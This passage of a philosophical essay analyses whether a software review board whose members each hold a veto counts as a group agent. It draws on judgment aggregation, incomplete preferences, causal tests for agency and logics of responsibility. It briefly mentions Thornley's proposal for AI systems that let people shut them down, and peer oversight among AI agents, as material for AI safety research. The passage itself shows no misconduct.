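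The reviewers' original judgments can't be lined up in this way. Only the safety reviewer thinks safety is inadequate, only the security reviewer thinks security is inadequate, and only the product reviewer thinks both are adequate. Each would have to stand at an end of the line, and a line has only two ends. If they differed only in strictness, the strictest might reject both security and safety, the next only safety, and the most lenient neither. A majority would then consistently accept security, reject safety and refuse the release.

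Discussion could align the reviewers by getting them to see their disagreement as one about how much risk to accept. This is less likely to work if the company chose them because they look for different kinds of problem. Even if it works, a unanimity rule can still leave the group without a judgment, because reviewers whose positions fall along a single scale of risk may still disagree.

A board could instead keep its agenda short. If it votes only on whether to release the software, that vote can't contradict any other. The theorems apply only to agendas with enough logical connections, and Dietrich and List have tried to identify those agendas. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (2009), they note that theorists knew which agendas allow a group to avoid dictatorship but only partly knew which ones allow it to avoid oligarchy.

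But a short agenda tends to grow. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier promises limit what it can consistently say. Similarly, a review board that has refused one release because of a weak login page will have to explain itself if it approves another with the same weakness. It could reply that each vote is independent of the others, but it would then give up the consistency over time that made it look like an agent.

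### Is it enough to explain what the board does?

Interpretivists think we have been asking too much of the board. They count a group as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires explains its conduct. They think gaps in its judgments don't matter much, since individuals have gaps too. Pettit partly agrees. He thinks that if a group endorses some premises, we can usually expect it to act on what follows from them, even if it has never voted on the conclusion. We fill in unspoken beliefs for individuals in the same way.

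Schmitt would object that groups lack the complex system of beliefs he requires of an agent. Popescu seems right that a more limited set of beliefs can suffice, but a review board still needs enough of them to guide its work.

The interpretivist's explanation can also go wrong for a board with vetoes. If each of three reviewers approves four releases out of five, and their objections are independent, all three approve only about half of the releases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). An outsider might conclude that the board is much more cautious than any of its members, which would predict how often it refuses but not what would change its decision. If the security and safety reviewers have both refused a release, repairing the login page satisfies only the security reviewer, and the safety reviewer's veto still blocks it. The company can predict the next vote by asking the three reviewers, and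 treating the board as a cautious agent adds nothing.

If the board has published its reasons and follows them after its members change, we need the board's own judgments, and not only its members' private opinions, to explain its decisions. A new reviewer may vote against her own inclinations because the board has already settled the question. Interpretivism therefore supports counting some boards as agents, but it gives much weaker support for counting those that consist only of vetoes.

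### What the board would have to add

The reviewers would have to vote on their reasons before they could become a group agent. If they can only mark "approve" or "refuse" on a form, the board has no view about security or safety to guide its decisions when something changes.

They would also need a way to resolve conflicts between their judgments. Pettit recommends a straw-vote procedure, which he regards as how a group makes up a mind of its own. The members vote on a question and check the result against their earlier votes. If it is consistent with them, they adopt it provisionally. If not, they find the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which to give up. In the reviewers' first disagreement, a majority would accept security and safety, and the conflict would appear on the third vote. Whatever they gave up, the board would end with at least one judgment that a majority had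 voted against.

A unanimous board's judgments can't conflict with each other at any one time, but they can conflict with last year's, because members change their minds or leave. More often, the board will reach no judgment because its members disagree. It could then agree on a default that fits its other judgments, as with the two fixes, or let one member settle questions that the others can't. Pettit admits that discussion may fail, and that a group whose members all refuse to give way might have to dissolve.

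A board with only a veto can stop a release but can't repair one. If its aim is to protect customers, it would sometimes need to order a test, demand a repair or withdraw a version already in use. Unless it has the authority to do these things and people who will carry out its decisions, it can't act on most of its judgments.

The group may also have to limit its members' vetoes. Pettit thinks a group agent can commit itself in ways that a collection of people can't. When the voice its members have authorized announces an intention, the announcement makes it the group's intention, so the group can't later claim to have misread its own mind. The group can even pledge not to change its mind. The board makes such a pledge if it tells customers that it will approve the next version once engineers have repaired the login page. But if a new security reviewer can refuse for any reason, she can break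 that pledge by herself. To keep it, the reviewers would have to agree that nobody may refuse a release on grounds that the board has already rejected.

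## The case that a committee with vetoes is an agent with incomplete preferences

A board in which anyone can block a proposal leaves many questions undecided, and List and Pettit doubted that most such groups could function. Wentworth (2019), however, argued in *Why Subagents?* that a committee in which each member can veto changes behaves like one sensible agent, provided we don't expect an agent to rank every pair of options.

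Economists usually model an agent with a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. People often defend this model with coherence arguments, in which they try to show that anything that doesn't maximize a utility function wastes resources or can be exploited. For example, suppose someone who has A prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps she has A again and is three pennies poorer.

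A trader can't exploit Wentworth's committee this way. In his example, two people share a pizza and change it only if neither objects. One likes pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other likes mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. They will add either topping to a plain pizza, and they will go from one topping to both. But they won't swap one topping for the other, because one of them would lose. Every change they accept leaves each of them at least as well off. If a series of changes brought them back to their original pizza, nobody could have gained or lost at any step, so a trader can't make them pay to end up where they started.

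The committee may refuse to swap pepperoni for mushrooms even if you add a dollar, because the dollar may not make up for the lost pepperoni. An indifferent agent would accept, so a committee that refuses is not indifferent between the toppings. It keeps whichever topping it has, so two committees with identical members can end up with different pizzas if they receive the same offers in a different order. Wentworth finds something similar in financial markets, where what traders will accept depends on how earlier trades distributed wealth among them. He concludes that a market can be impossible to exploit even if it doesn't maximize a utility function.

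For a review board, the present state is the software already in use, so the board is conservative even if no reviewer is fond of old software. The model is less helpful when there is no present state to keep. If a company must choose between two versions of its first product, and each version has a supporter on the board, the board's preferences don't settle which one it will release.

### How many members does the committee need?

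Wentworth also argues in the other direction, from preferences to committees. Take any agent with a finite number of options whose preferences contain no cycles. He claims that we can describe it as a committee with vetoes, even if it is one person. To do this, we place the options in a space with several axes, where each axis measures the utility of one imaginary member. The agent accepts a change from A to B exactly when B is at least as high as A on every axis:

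The committee accepts A → B if and only if *u*ᵢ(B) ≥ *u*ᵢ(A) for every member *i*.

The smallest number of axes that works is the order dimension of the preferences. The pizza example has an order dimension of two.

Suppose a company can ship any combination of a security fix, a safety fix and a quality fix, and it accepts a new version only if that version keeps every fix it already has. Three members can represent this policy if each cares about a different fix, but two members can't. The company won't give up the security fix to get the other two, so some member must prefer the security fix alone to the other two together. Nobody objects to adding the quality fix to the safety fix, so that member must also prefer the security fix alone to the safety fix alone. By the same reasoning, the member who blocks giving up the safety fix must prefer the safety fix alone to the security fix alone,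 so these must be two different members. The same is true of any pair of fixes, so the committee needs three members.

The imaginary members don't have to match any real ones. If the three reviewers rank every version in the same way, the order dimension is one, and an outsider who saw only their decisions couldn't tell that there were three reviewers. A single person who can't decide between two jobs may have an order dimension of two. Wentworth suggests that people may really contain competing subagents, but his argument about order dimension doesn't show that they do.

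### How two vetoes can leave everyone worse off

Now suppose the committee has only the safety and product reviewers. X is the current version of the software. Y adds popular features but protects customers less well, and Z drops some of those features and adds stronger protection. The engineers can build Z only from Y, so the committee must first decide whether to go from X to Y.

| Proposed change | Safety reviewer's utility | Product reviewer's utility | Result |
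|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 2 → 1 | 2 → 5 | safety reviewer vetoes |
| Y to Z | 1 → 3 | 5 → 3 | product reviewer vetoes |
| X to Z | 2 → 3 | 2 → 3 | would pass, but is not on offer |

The committee stays at X, although both reviewers prefer Z to X. The later offer to move from Y to Z doesn't help, because the committee never reached Y. Even if it had, the product reviewer would have vetoed the move to Z.

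The example also shows why we can't give unranked options equal utility. The committee doesn't rank X against Y, or Y against Z, so all three would have the same utility, but the committee prefers Z to X.

Wentworth later decided his original claim was wrong, because members in this position can do better by giving up some of their vetoes. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes a contract that the members sign before any offers arrive. In the software example, the safety reviewer would agree not to block the change from X to Y, and the product reviewer would agree not to block the change from Y to Z. The committee then moves from X to Y and then to Z, and each reviewer's utility rises from 2 to 3. The committee now acts as if it ranked Z above Y and Y above X, so its preferences over the three versions are complete.

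Whether the reviewers will sign depends on how likely the second offer is. Let *p* be the probability that the engineers manage to turn Y into Z. Under the contract, the reviewers' expected utilities are:

- Safety reviewer: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- Product reviewer: 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 2*p*

Without the contract, each reviewer gets 2. The product reviewer gains from the contract at any value of *p*, but the safety reviewer gains only if Z is more likely than not.

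Wentworth and Lorell deal with unequal chances by making the waivers random. In their example, John and David share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushrooms, but John ranks anchovies last and David ranks them first. John may waive his veto on switching from mushrooms to anchovies, and David may waive his on switching from anchovies to pepperoni. They choose the probabilities so that they have anchovies as often as before.

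Suppose there are 90 pairs of people like John and David. Thirty pairs have mushrooms and will be offered anchovies, while 60 have anchovies and will be offered pepperoni. If John's waiver always applies and David's applies half the time, 30 pairs make each change. The number with anchovies stays at 60, but 30 fewer have mushrooms and 30 more have pepperoni. If everyone signs before learning which offer they will get, everyone can expect to gain.

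They claim that such a gain is possible whenever a system prefers B to A but ranks neither against some third option C. X, Z and Y fit this pattern. If no such trio exists, they argue, we can sort the options into groups of equals and number the groups, which gives the system a utility function. Committees with vetoes should therefore tend towards complete preferences, unless bargaining breaks down.

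Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and point out several gaps. In their main argument, an offer replaces whatever topping the pair has, whereas the engineers can produce Z only from Y. When an offer depends on the current option, members must consider what each option could lead to as well as how much they like it. They must also agree about which offers are likely. If the product reviewer is confident that Z will arrive and the safety reviewer isn't, they may not find terms that suit them both. It is also odd for members to plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote.

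If the safety reviewer does plan ahead when she votes, she doesn't need to waive anything. She will approve Y if she can rely on the product reviewer to approve Z. But once the committee has Y, the product reviewer does better by breaking her word, since she gets 5 from Y and only 3 from Z. Gilbert could say that she owes the safety reviewer her approval, but she could still refuse, so the contract has to take away her veto. Alternatively, the company could put both changes into one proposal, which both reviewers would approve.

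### Can an agent keep its preferences incomplete?

Wentworth and Lorell wrote partly in response to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down. If incomplete preferences always tend to become complete, such a design might not last.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that none of the theorems cited in coherence arguments shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk doing worse than it could have done. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid that risk by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose a person with the committee's preferences starts with Z, and can swap it for Y and then swap Y for X. She doesn't rank Y against Z or X, so she might make both swaps and end up with X, which she likes less than Z. Under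 Thornley's policy, she may swap Z for Y but must then refuse X.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a formal rule that also prevents an agent from missing gains. Petersen adapts it from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. An agent following Petersen's rule compares whole plans instead of single steps. It rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, and may choose any of the rest. It can switch plans partway through, but not to one it had reason to rule out earlier.

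A person who follows this rule and starts with X can plan to stay at X, stop at Y, or go on to Z. She rules out staying at X because Z is better. She may then choose either Y or Z, since she doesn't rank them. She avoids the committee's mistake without signing a contract or completing her preferences.

Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. His results also cover uncertain outcomes, which Wentworth left as an open problem. If the agent picks a new plan at each step, the proof requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this condition if the agent works backwards from the possible final choices.

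Such an agent might still come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as reasonably have gone to the water. Setting off doesn't have to mean that the mule has completed its preferences, because a choice between unranked options doesn't commit it to making the same choice tomorrow. Petersen also finds that if an agent doesn't foresee all its later choices, its preferences may become somewhat more complete as new options appear, but only up to a fixed limit.

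Petersen's reply works better for a single agent than for a committee with vetoes. His rule allows the agent to stop at Y, but the safety reviewer would veto any plan that might stop there, because she is worse off with Y than with X. The committee can't simply adopt the plan to reach Z either, because the product reviewer can still block the second step. The committee gets stuck because its two members need a binding agreement to reach Z, whereas a person with the same preferences only needs to plan ahead. We miss this difference if we treat the committee as one agent with incomplete preferences.

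### When members pool their preferences

Instead of voting on changes, members might combine how strongly they favor each outcome. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study when this benefits everyone. They are mainly interested in neural networks, which may contain competing tendencies. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes that it favors. If member *i* gives outcome *o* the probability *P*ᵢ(*o*), its utility from that outcome is log *P*ᵢ(*o*). The group's probabilities are a weighted product of the members':

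*P*(*o*) is proportional to *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ, where the weights β add up to one.

In this theory, unanimity depends on expected utilities rather than votes. A group is unanimous if every member's expected utility is at least as high under the group's probabilities as under the member's own. It is strictly unanimous if every member's expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities.

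Lee and colleagues prove that strict unanimity is impossible when there are only two outcomes. Suppose one reviewer gives "release" a probability of 80% and another gives it 60%. With equal weights, the group gives it about 71%. Both reviewers favor releasing, so each does better as release becomes more likely, and the group's 71% is a gain for the second reviewer but a loss for the first. If they favored different outcomes, both would lose, because the group would give each reviewer's favorite a lower probability than she gave it herself.

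With a third outcome, both reviewers can gain. Suppose the company could also release the software to a small group of customers, and both reviewers give that outcome a probability of 90%. One gives a full release 9% and no release 1%, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the group gives the limited release 93.75% and each of the other outcomes 3.125%. Each reviewer's expected utility rises from about −0.358 to −0.318, because pooling makes the outcome they agree on more likely. Lee and colleagues show that groups in which every member gains exist whenever there are at least three outcomes. However, some combinations of members can't form such a group under any weights.

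Despite the impossibility result, reviewers can all approve a release when their only options are to approve or refuse. A reviewer compares the new version with the old one when she votes, but compares the group's probabilities with her own when she pools her preferences. All three reviewers can therefore prefer a release to no release, and vote for it, even if one of them favors it more strongly than the pooled probabilities support.

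Pooling allows something like a veto. If any member with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the group does too. But Lee and colleagues assume in their theorems that every member gives every outcome some positive probability, so no member exercises this veto in them.

Lee and colleagues also prove that we can divide any agent of this kind into two or more different members, and into as many as we like. This is a good reason not to read too much into such divisions. They point out that the members in their theory needn't correspond to any identifiable part of a real network.

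### Would the board choose differently if its choices had different effects?

Wentworth's argument about order dimension is that an agent can be represented as a committee. It doesn't follow that every committee is an agent. A committee whose members have fixed utilities does have preferences without cycles, but we can say the same of a ratchet, which has no aims. It moves in only one direction, so we can describe it as preferring each position to the one before.

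Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a causal test that a ratchet would fail. They count something as an agent if it would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there is an agent, because it would go left if someone started putting the cheese mostly on the left and it had a chance to learn this.

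Under the company's approval rule, a program releases the software once it has three approvals. It would do so even if the release would now erase customers' files, so the rule alone isn't an agent under this test. Kenton and colleagues say the same about an ordinary thermostat, which wouldn't adapt if somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the room. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, the rule together with the managers who write and revise it could pass the test.

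Each reviewer passes the test for agency if she would refuse the release on learning what it would do to customers' files. Kenton and colleagues also test what an agent cares about for its own sake, by cutting the link between something the agent responds to and its further effects and seeing whether the agent still responds to it. This second test can distinguish reviewers who are both agents but have different aims. Suppose the company stops using the reviewers' certificates to decide on releases. A security reviewer who aims only to report accurately would still want her certificate to match the test results, while one who cares about the certificate only because it affects the release would lose interest in it.

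For the board as a whole, the number of agents depends on which variables we include in our model. Kenton and colleagues assign decisions to the same agent if those decisions serve the same utility. If the model has one variable for customers' safety, and all three reviewers care about it for its own sake, their votes count as the decisions of one agent. If the model has a separate variable for how satisfied each reviewer is with customers' safety, they count as the decisions of three. In the example with X, Y and Z, the safety and product reviewers have different utilities, so the method gives two agents.

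Kenton and colleagues accept that the same system can have different numbers of agents when modelled at different levels of detail. In one of their examples, a learning system has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to follow the critic's advice, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so a detailed model has two agents. A simpler model that leaves out some of the variables has only one, and they consider it accurate too.

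We could simplify the review in the same way, by replacing the three votes with a single variable for the board's decision. If the reviewers would refuse a release that erased customers' files, the board's decision would change and the board would pass the test. But we should be cautious about this result. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents assuming that every agent maximizes expected utility. The committee that stays at X doesn't maximize any utility function over the three versions, so the proof doesn't cover a model that treats it as one agent.

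The unanimity rule also makes it easy for a board to pass this test. If the safety reviewer reads the warning about customers' files and refuses, the board's decision changes, even if her two colleagues approve everything that reaches them and only she has adapted. A change would be more impressive if all three had been going to refuse a release and then learned that it would protect customers from a serious attack, because the board's decision would change only if each of them responded to the news.

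## When approvals come one after another

Belnap and Perloff define joint agency only for simultaneous choices, because they think we first need to understand how one person's successive choices fit together. But approvals in a company usually arrive over hours or days, and under a unanimity rule their order can change who counts as having released the software.

### The last signature

Suppose the security reviewer votes at ten o'clock, the safety reviewer at eleven and the product reviewer at noon. Each can see the earlier votes, nobody can withdraw an approval, and the first refusal ends the review. All three approve, and the software is released at one.

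At ten, only the security reviewer has a choice. Her approval doesn't guarantee the release, because a colleague could still refuse. Adding her colleagues to the set makes no difference, because neither of them chooses anything at ten. The same reasoning applies at eleven. At noon, though, the software will go out if the product reviewer approves and won't if she refuses. By approving, she therefore meets both conditions for seeing to the release on her own.

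So the product reviewer is the only strict agent of the release. The three reviewers together see to the release in the plain sense, but so does every other set that contains her, including the set of her and the receptionist. Her two colleagues are not essential to any of these sets, so they count as mere bystanders. This example shows why Belnap and Perloff warn that their terms need care when choices come in sequence.

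If the safety and product reviewers had voted together at noon, those two would have been the strict agent. All three are the strict agent only if they choose at the same moment, so the theorem that strict joint agency is itself agentive applies to a unanimous board only when its members vote simultaneously. Ludwig's account doesn't have this problem, because he can say that the three approvals together constitute the decision, whatever their order.

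Some organizations do require approvals to be simultaneous. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, describe how the United States launches Minuteman II nuclear missiles. After the President orders a launch, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that one person can't turn both. In Naumov and Tao's simplified version, the two officers strictly launch the missiles together. But on Belnap and Perloff's definition, the President, whose choice came earlier, is a mere bystander to the launch. He saw to it that the officers were obliged to turn their keys, but hardly anyone would accept that this was his only part in the launch.

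### Approvals that reviewers can withdraw

The company could let reviewers withdraw their approvals until the software goes out. Suppose that at one o'clock a program prompts all three to confirm, and releases the software only if they all do. Each reviewer then has a choice at the same moment, and each confirmation is essential. The trio is therefore the strict agent again, regardless of who approved first that morning.

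Without a final confirmation, it is harder to say when the board acts. If the reviewers can withdraw at any time before one o'clock, there is no last moment at which somebody could still withdraw. Belnap and Perloff exclude such cases for simplicity, by assuming that any series of real choices that comes to an end has a last member. A real computer system probably satisfies this assumption, since it must check the approvals for the last time at some point. But the example shows that the board can act as one, in Belnap and Perloff's sense, only if there is a last moment at which every reviewer could still have stopped the release.

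The company also has to end everyone's right to withdraw at the same time. If the security reviewer can withdraw until noon and the product reviewer until one, the product reviewer again decides alone. Reviewers also have to be able to use the right. A reviewer who approved on Monday and is on a long flight when the software is released can't in practice withdraw, even if the company's policy allows it.

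### Plans instead of single choices

Another reply is to consider each reviewer's plan for the whole review. If all three plan to approve when their turn comes, their plans together guarantee the release, and no two of them would guarantee it. The trio is then a strict joint agent even though its members act at different times. Belnap and Perloff left such strategies out of their paper, but other logicians have since developed the idea.

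*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) raises two objections to using plans to assign responsibility. Its example is clemency in Montana, where until 2015 a prisoner could get it only if a state board recommended it and the Governor then granted it. Suppose the Board denies a petition that the Governor had also planned to reject. The Governor's plan was enough to keep the prisoner in prison. The first objection is that nobody else can observe this plan. The second is that, even if we knew about it, holding the Governor responsible would accuse him of a "thoughtcrime", because he never had occasion to act.

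Neither objection has much force when everyone approves. Each reviewer votes only once, so her approval reveals her whole plan. But she may not have had a plan. In the formal theory, everyone commits to a strategy at the start, but a conscientious product reviewer might not decide until she has finished her checks at noon. Attributing the software's release to the three plans would then credit her with a decision she hadn't yet made at ten.

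### Who could have prevented it?

We could also stop asking who settled the result and ask who could have prevented it. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, make this idea precise. They represent a decision as a tree. At each branching point, or node, one agent chooses which branch to follow, and each path ends in a result such as "released" or "not released". To find the nodes from which an agent can guarantee a particular result, start at the ends of the tree and work backwards:

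- An end with that result is a winning node for her.
- A node where she chooses is winning if at least one branch leads to a winning node.
- A node where somebody else chooses is winning if every branch leads to a winning node.

An agent is responsible for a result if, at some node on the path to it, she could have guaranteed a different result. Responsibility is diffused if two or more agents are responsible for the same result. An agent is a dictator at a node if she can guarantee any possible result from there, and a dictator over the whole procedure if she can do so from the start.

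Naumov and Tao illustrate these definitions with the presidential veto. Congress can reject a bill or send it to the President, who can sign or veto it. If he vetoes it, Congress can override him or let the bill die. Suppose the President vetoes a bill and Congress lets it die. The President could have made it law by signing it, and Congress could have by overriding him, so both are responsible for its failure.

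Congress is also a dictator in this model, because it can kill a bill by rejecting it and enact one by passing it and then overriding any veto. So a procedure can have a dictator and still diffuse responsibility. Under the earlier Articles of Confederation there was no President to veto bills, so only Congress was responsible for whether they passed.

The example treats Congress as one agent, although hundreds of people vote in it and no single member can override a veto. Anyone who uses such a model must decide who the agents are before drawing the tree, so they can't use the model to find out whether a board is one agent.

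Lawmaking in the American colonies is a closer match for the three reviewers. In ten of the colonies, a bill became law only if the Assembly passed it and neither the Governor nor the King vetoed it. Each of the three could block a bill, but none could ensure that it became law. When a bill did become law, all three were responsible, since any of them could have stopped it.

### Why avoiding diffusion takes a dictator

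Naumov and Tao prove two theorems about procedures of this kind:

- If there are only two agents and responsibility is never diffused, one of them is a dictator.
- If there are more agents and responsibility is never diffused, the procedure is an "elected dictatorship", which means that every path through the tree includes a node at which somebody is a dictator.

Suppose one person in a company's review can either end it by refusing or pass it to a colleague, who then approves or refuses. If the colleague approves, either of them could have prevented the approval, so both are responsible for it. The company can avoid this shared responsibility only by taking away the first person's power to settle the result, though she may still choose who will settle it.

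The full proof replaces each procedure with the smallest one that leaves everybody's powers unchanged. If responsibility is never diffused, whoever makes the final choice on any path through this smaller procedure can choose any of the results. With two agents, we can then treat the procedure as a contest to become dictator first. Game theorists have shown that one player can always force a win in such a contest, so that player is in effect a dictator from the start.

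With three agents, nobody has to be in control at the start. In Naumov and Tao's hypothetical example, the Assembly sends a bill to either the King or the Governor. If the King receives it, he decides alone. If the Governor receives it, he can pass it to the King or return it to the Assembly, and whichever he chooses then decides alone. A company could run its reviews this way and always have exactly one person to hold responsible, but that person could release software that both her colleagues thought dangerous.

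The sequential unanimity rule isn't an elected dictatorship. If the security reviewer refuses at ten, nobody on that path ever had the power to guarantee a release. The theorem therefore implies that the rule must sometimes diffuse responsibility. The converse of the theorem is false, because the presidential veto gives us a dictator as well as diffusion. (Naumov and Tao's introduction denies that the veto procedure is an elected dictatorship, but it is one on their own definition.)

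The theorems assume that agents act one at a time and know everything that has happened so far. Naumov and Tao mention a majority vote by paper ballot as a procedure that avoids both diffusion and dictatorship. With three voters, no single voter can guarantee either result, so nobody is responsible for the outcome. In their paper on responsibility gaps, they describe a university dean who hands an unpopular decision to a three-member committee that votes this way. The committee members are never responsible for the outcome, but the dean always is, since he could have made the decision himself.

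Under a unanimity rule, paper ballots would still leave all three reviewers responsible for the release, because each can stop it whatever her colleagues write. Jiang and Naumov point out that if responsibility is diffused when people choose simultaneously, having them choose one after another can't remove the diffusion, since each can still prevent the result in the same way.

### Three reviewers in order

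If all three reviewers approve in turn, all three are responsible for the release. If the product reviewer refuses after her colleagues have approved, she alone is responsible for the refusal, because only she ever had the power to guarantee a release.

Now suppose the safety reviewer refuses at eleven. She couldn't have guaranteed a release by approving, because the product reviewer could still have refused at noon. Nobody else could have guaranteed one either, so on Naumov and Tao's definition, nobody is responsible for the failure. They call this a responsibility gap. The same is true if the security reviewer refuses at ten.

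Responsibility for a refusal therefore depends on the order of the votes. If only the safety reviewer objects, she is responsible for blocking the release when she votes last, but not when she votes first or second. Someone who wanted to block releases without being responsible could offer to vote first.

If the votes were sealed, the gap would extend to the last reviewer too, because she couldn't know that her approval would be enough. Naumov and Tao give the example of Bob, who draws one of two straws from Alice's hand. He could have drawn the other one, but it seems wrong to blame him when he couldn't tell them apart. If responsibility requires knowing how to get a different result, a last reviewer who refuses without seeing the other votes isn't responsible either.

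Changing the order of choices can sometimes close a gap. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team that must present a man and a woman in costumes of the same color. If Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes separately, none of them can guarantee a match. If the two men choose first, Ann can match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team has no match. But under a unanimity rule with any fixed order, the first voter can refuse before anyone has had the power to guarantee a release.

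### Is anyone responsible for an early refusal?

Someone could argue that the gap reflects a fact about the refusal. The safety reviewer didn't have the power to release the software, and it might not have gone out even if she had approved. The product reviewer might have refused anyway, in which case saying that the safety reviewer kept the new version from customers would overstate what she did.

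But the same reasoning implies that a President who fails to order a nuclear launch isn't responsible for the missiles' staying in their silos, since one of the officers might not have turned a key. Naumov and Tao accept this for their sense of responsibility, but add that he is responsible in the different sense of having seen to it that the missiles stayed there. This second sense is important because the President made certain that there would be no launch, just as the safety reviewer made certain that there would be no release.

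The definition also goes beyond what the principle behind it requires. Naumov and Tao take that principle from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. It holds that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. The safety reviewer could have approved, so the principle gives us no reason to excuse her refusal. The gap appears only when we ask whether she could have guaranteed a different *outcome*. The principle also makes the ability to do otherwise only necessary for responsibility, whereas Naumov and Tao treat the power to prevent an outcome as both necessary and sufficient. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) acknowledge in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that Frankfurt himself constructed cases in which the principle seems to fail.

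Shi proposes another definition to use alongside the power to prevent. An agent is responsible for seeing to a result if she could guarantee it from the start, kept that power throughout, and made the choice that ruled out the last alternative. Each reviewer can guarantee from the start that the release fails, and she keeps that power until she approves. So whoever refuses is responsible for the failure, even if she votes first.

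The table compares the definitions when the order is security, safety, product.

| Votes | Result | Settled the result by her own choice | Could have guaranteed the opposite result | Responsible for seeing to it, on Shi's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve | released | product | all three | nobody |
| Security and safety approve, product refuses | not released | product | product | product |
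| Security approves, safety refuses | not released | safety | nobody | safety |
| Security refuses | not released | security | nobody | security |

On Shi's definition, nobody is responsible for seeing to the release. The product reviewer removed the last possibility of failure, but at ten o'clock she couldn't have guaranteed that the software would go out. Shi defends requiring this power from the start with the example of a doctor who ignores a patient who might die for six days, then cures him on the seventh. The cure was the doctor's doing, but we wouldn't praise her for guaranteeing his recovery, since he could have died while he waited.

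Shi keeps both kinds of responsibility and proves that neither can be defined in terms of the other. Together they give plausible answers about the review. All three reviewers are responsible for a release because each could have stopped it, and a reviewer who refuses is responsible for the failure because she made it certain. This seems better than saying that early refusals are nobody's responsibility.

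Shi also proves that his two kinds of responsibility never leave a gap when there are two agents. With three agents, they can leave one, as the history of the Montana procedure shows. In 2014 Barry Beach, who was serving 100 years for murder, petitioned for clemency. The Governor supported him, but the Board had made clear that it would deny the petition. Legislators then introduced a bill to let the Governor grant clemency without the Board's support.

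Suppose the Legislature had rejected the bill and the Board had then denied the petition. On Shi's definitions, nobody would have been responsible for keeping Beach in prison. The Board could not have guaranteed that outcome at the start, because the Legislature could have removed its veto. This conclusion is hard to accept, since the Board would have denied the same petition, with the same effect, if there had been no bill. Similarly, a security reviewer should still be responsible for her refusal even if an executive could have suspended the review that morning. We can avoid this result by asking what the reviewers could guarantee when the review began and ignoring earlier decisions about the rules.

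Shi answers by asking who is responsible for the gap itself. The Legislature could have prevented it by passing the bill, so the Legislature is responsible for the lack of a responsible party. He proves that if we keep asking this question about any remaining gaps, eventually none are left. In a company, the answer would often be the managers who wrote the approval rule. In Beach's case, Montana's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted him clemency that November.

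### What a group could have done

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes an approach that applies to coalitions as well as to the individuals considered so far. In one sense of responsibility it describes, a coalition is responsible only if it could have avoided the outcome at some point and knew that it could. The three reviewers together could have released the software at ten o'clock, and presumably knew it. They therefore meet this condition if the release fails, even when the security reviewer refuses first and her colleagues never vote.

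Unlike strict joint agency, this gives us a sense in which the board failed to release the software. But it would be unfair to blame each member for what the coalition is responsible for, because the safety and product reviewers might have been eager to approve.

The power to prevent a release is also a poor measure of individual blame when the release goes wrong. Suppose the security reviewer knew about a serious flaw and approved anyway, without telling her colleagues. Naumov and Tao's definition makes all three reviewers responsible for the release in the same way. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) distinguishes causal responsibility, which requires only causing an outcome, from responsibility for causing it knowingly and from responsibility for causing it both knowingly and intentionally. We can then say that the three reviewers share control over the release, but only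 the security reviewer knowingly released flawed software.

### Diffusion as a safeguard

Naumov and Tao regard diffusion as generally undesirable because it can lead to a "circle of blame", in which everyone points to somebody else. In a later paper, Mohsen and Naumov treat much the same property as desirable. They say that a procedure has "peer *k*-oversight" if, for every harmful outcome, at least *k* agents are responsible, meaning that each had the power to prevent it at some point. They propose this as a way to design groups of AI agents that can catch one another's mistakes.

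If the harm is a dangerous release, the unanimity rule provides three-fold oversight, because any one reviewer can stop the release even if the other two are careless or conspire to approve it. Mohsen and Naumov also prove that if *k*-fold oversight is possible under some division of the decisions, *k* agents are enough to provide it. A company that wants three people to each be able to stop every dangerous release therefore needs only three reviewers.

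The unanimity rule provides no oversight when the harm is a failure to release an urgent repair. A single early refusal blocks the repair, and nobody else can prevent that. Although the rule gives customers three chances to avoid a bad release, a mistaken refusal stands unless the company allows an appeal.

Three vetoes are three real checks against bad releases only if the reviewers use them independently. The product reviewer can stop the release, but if she sees two approvals and assumes her colleagues have already found any serious problems, she may not look very hard.

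## How people vote and assign blame when every vote is needed

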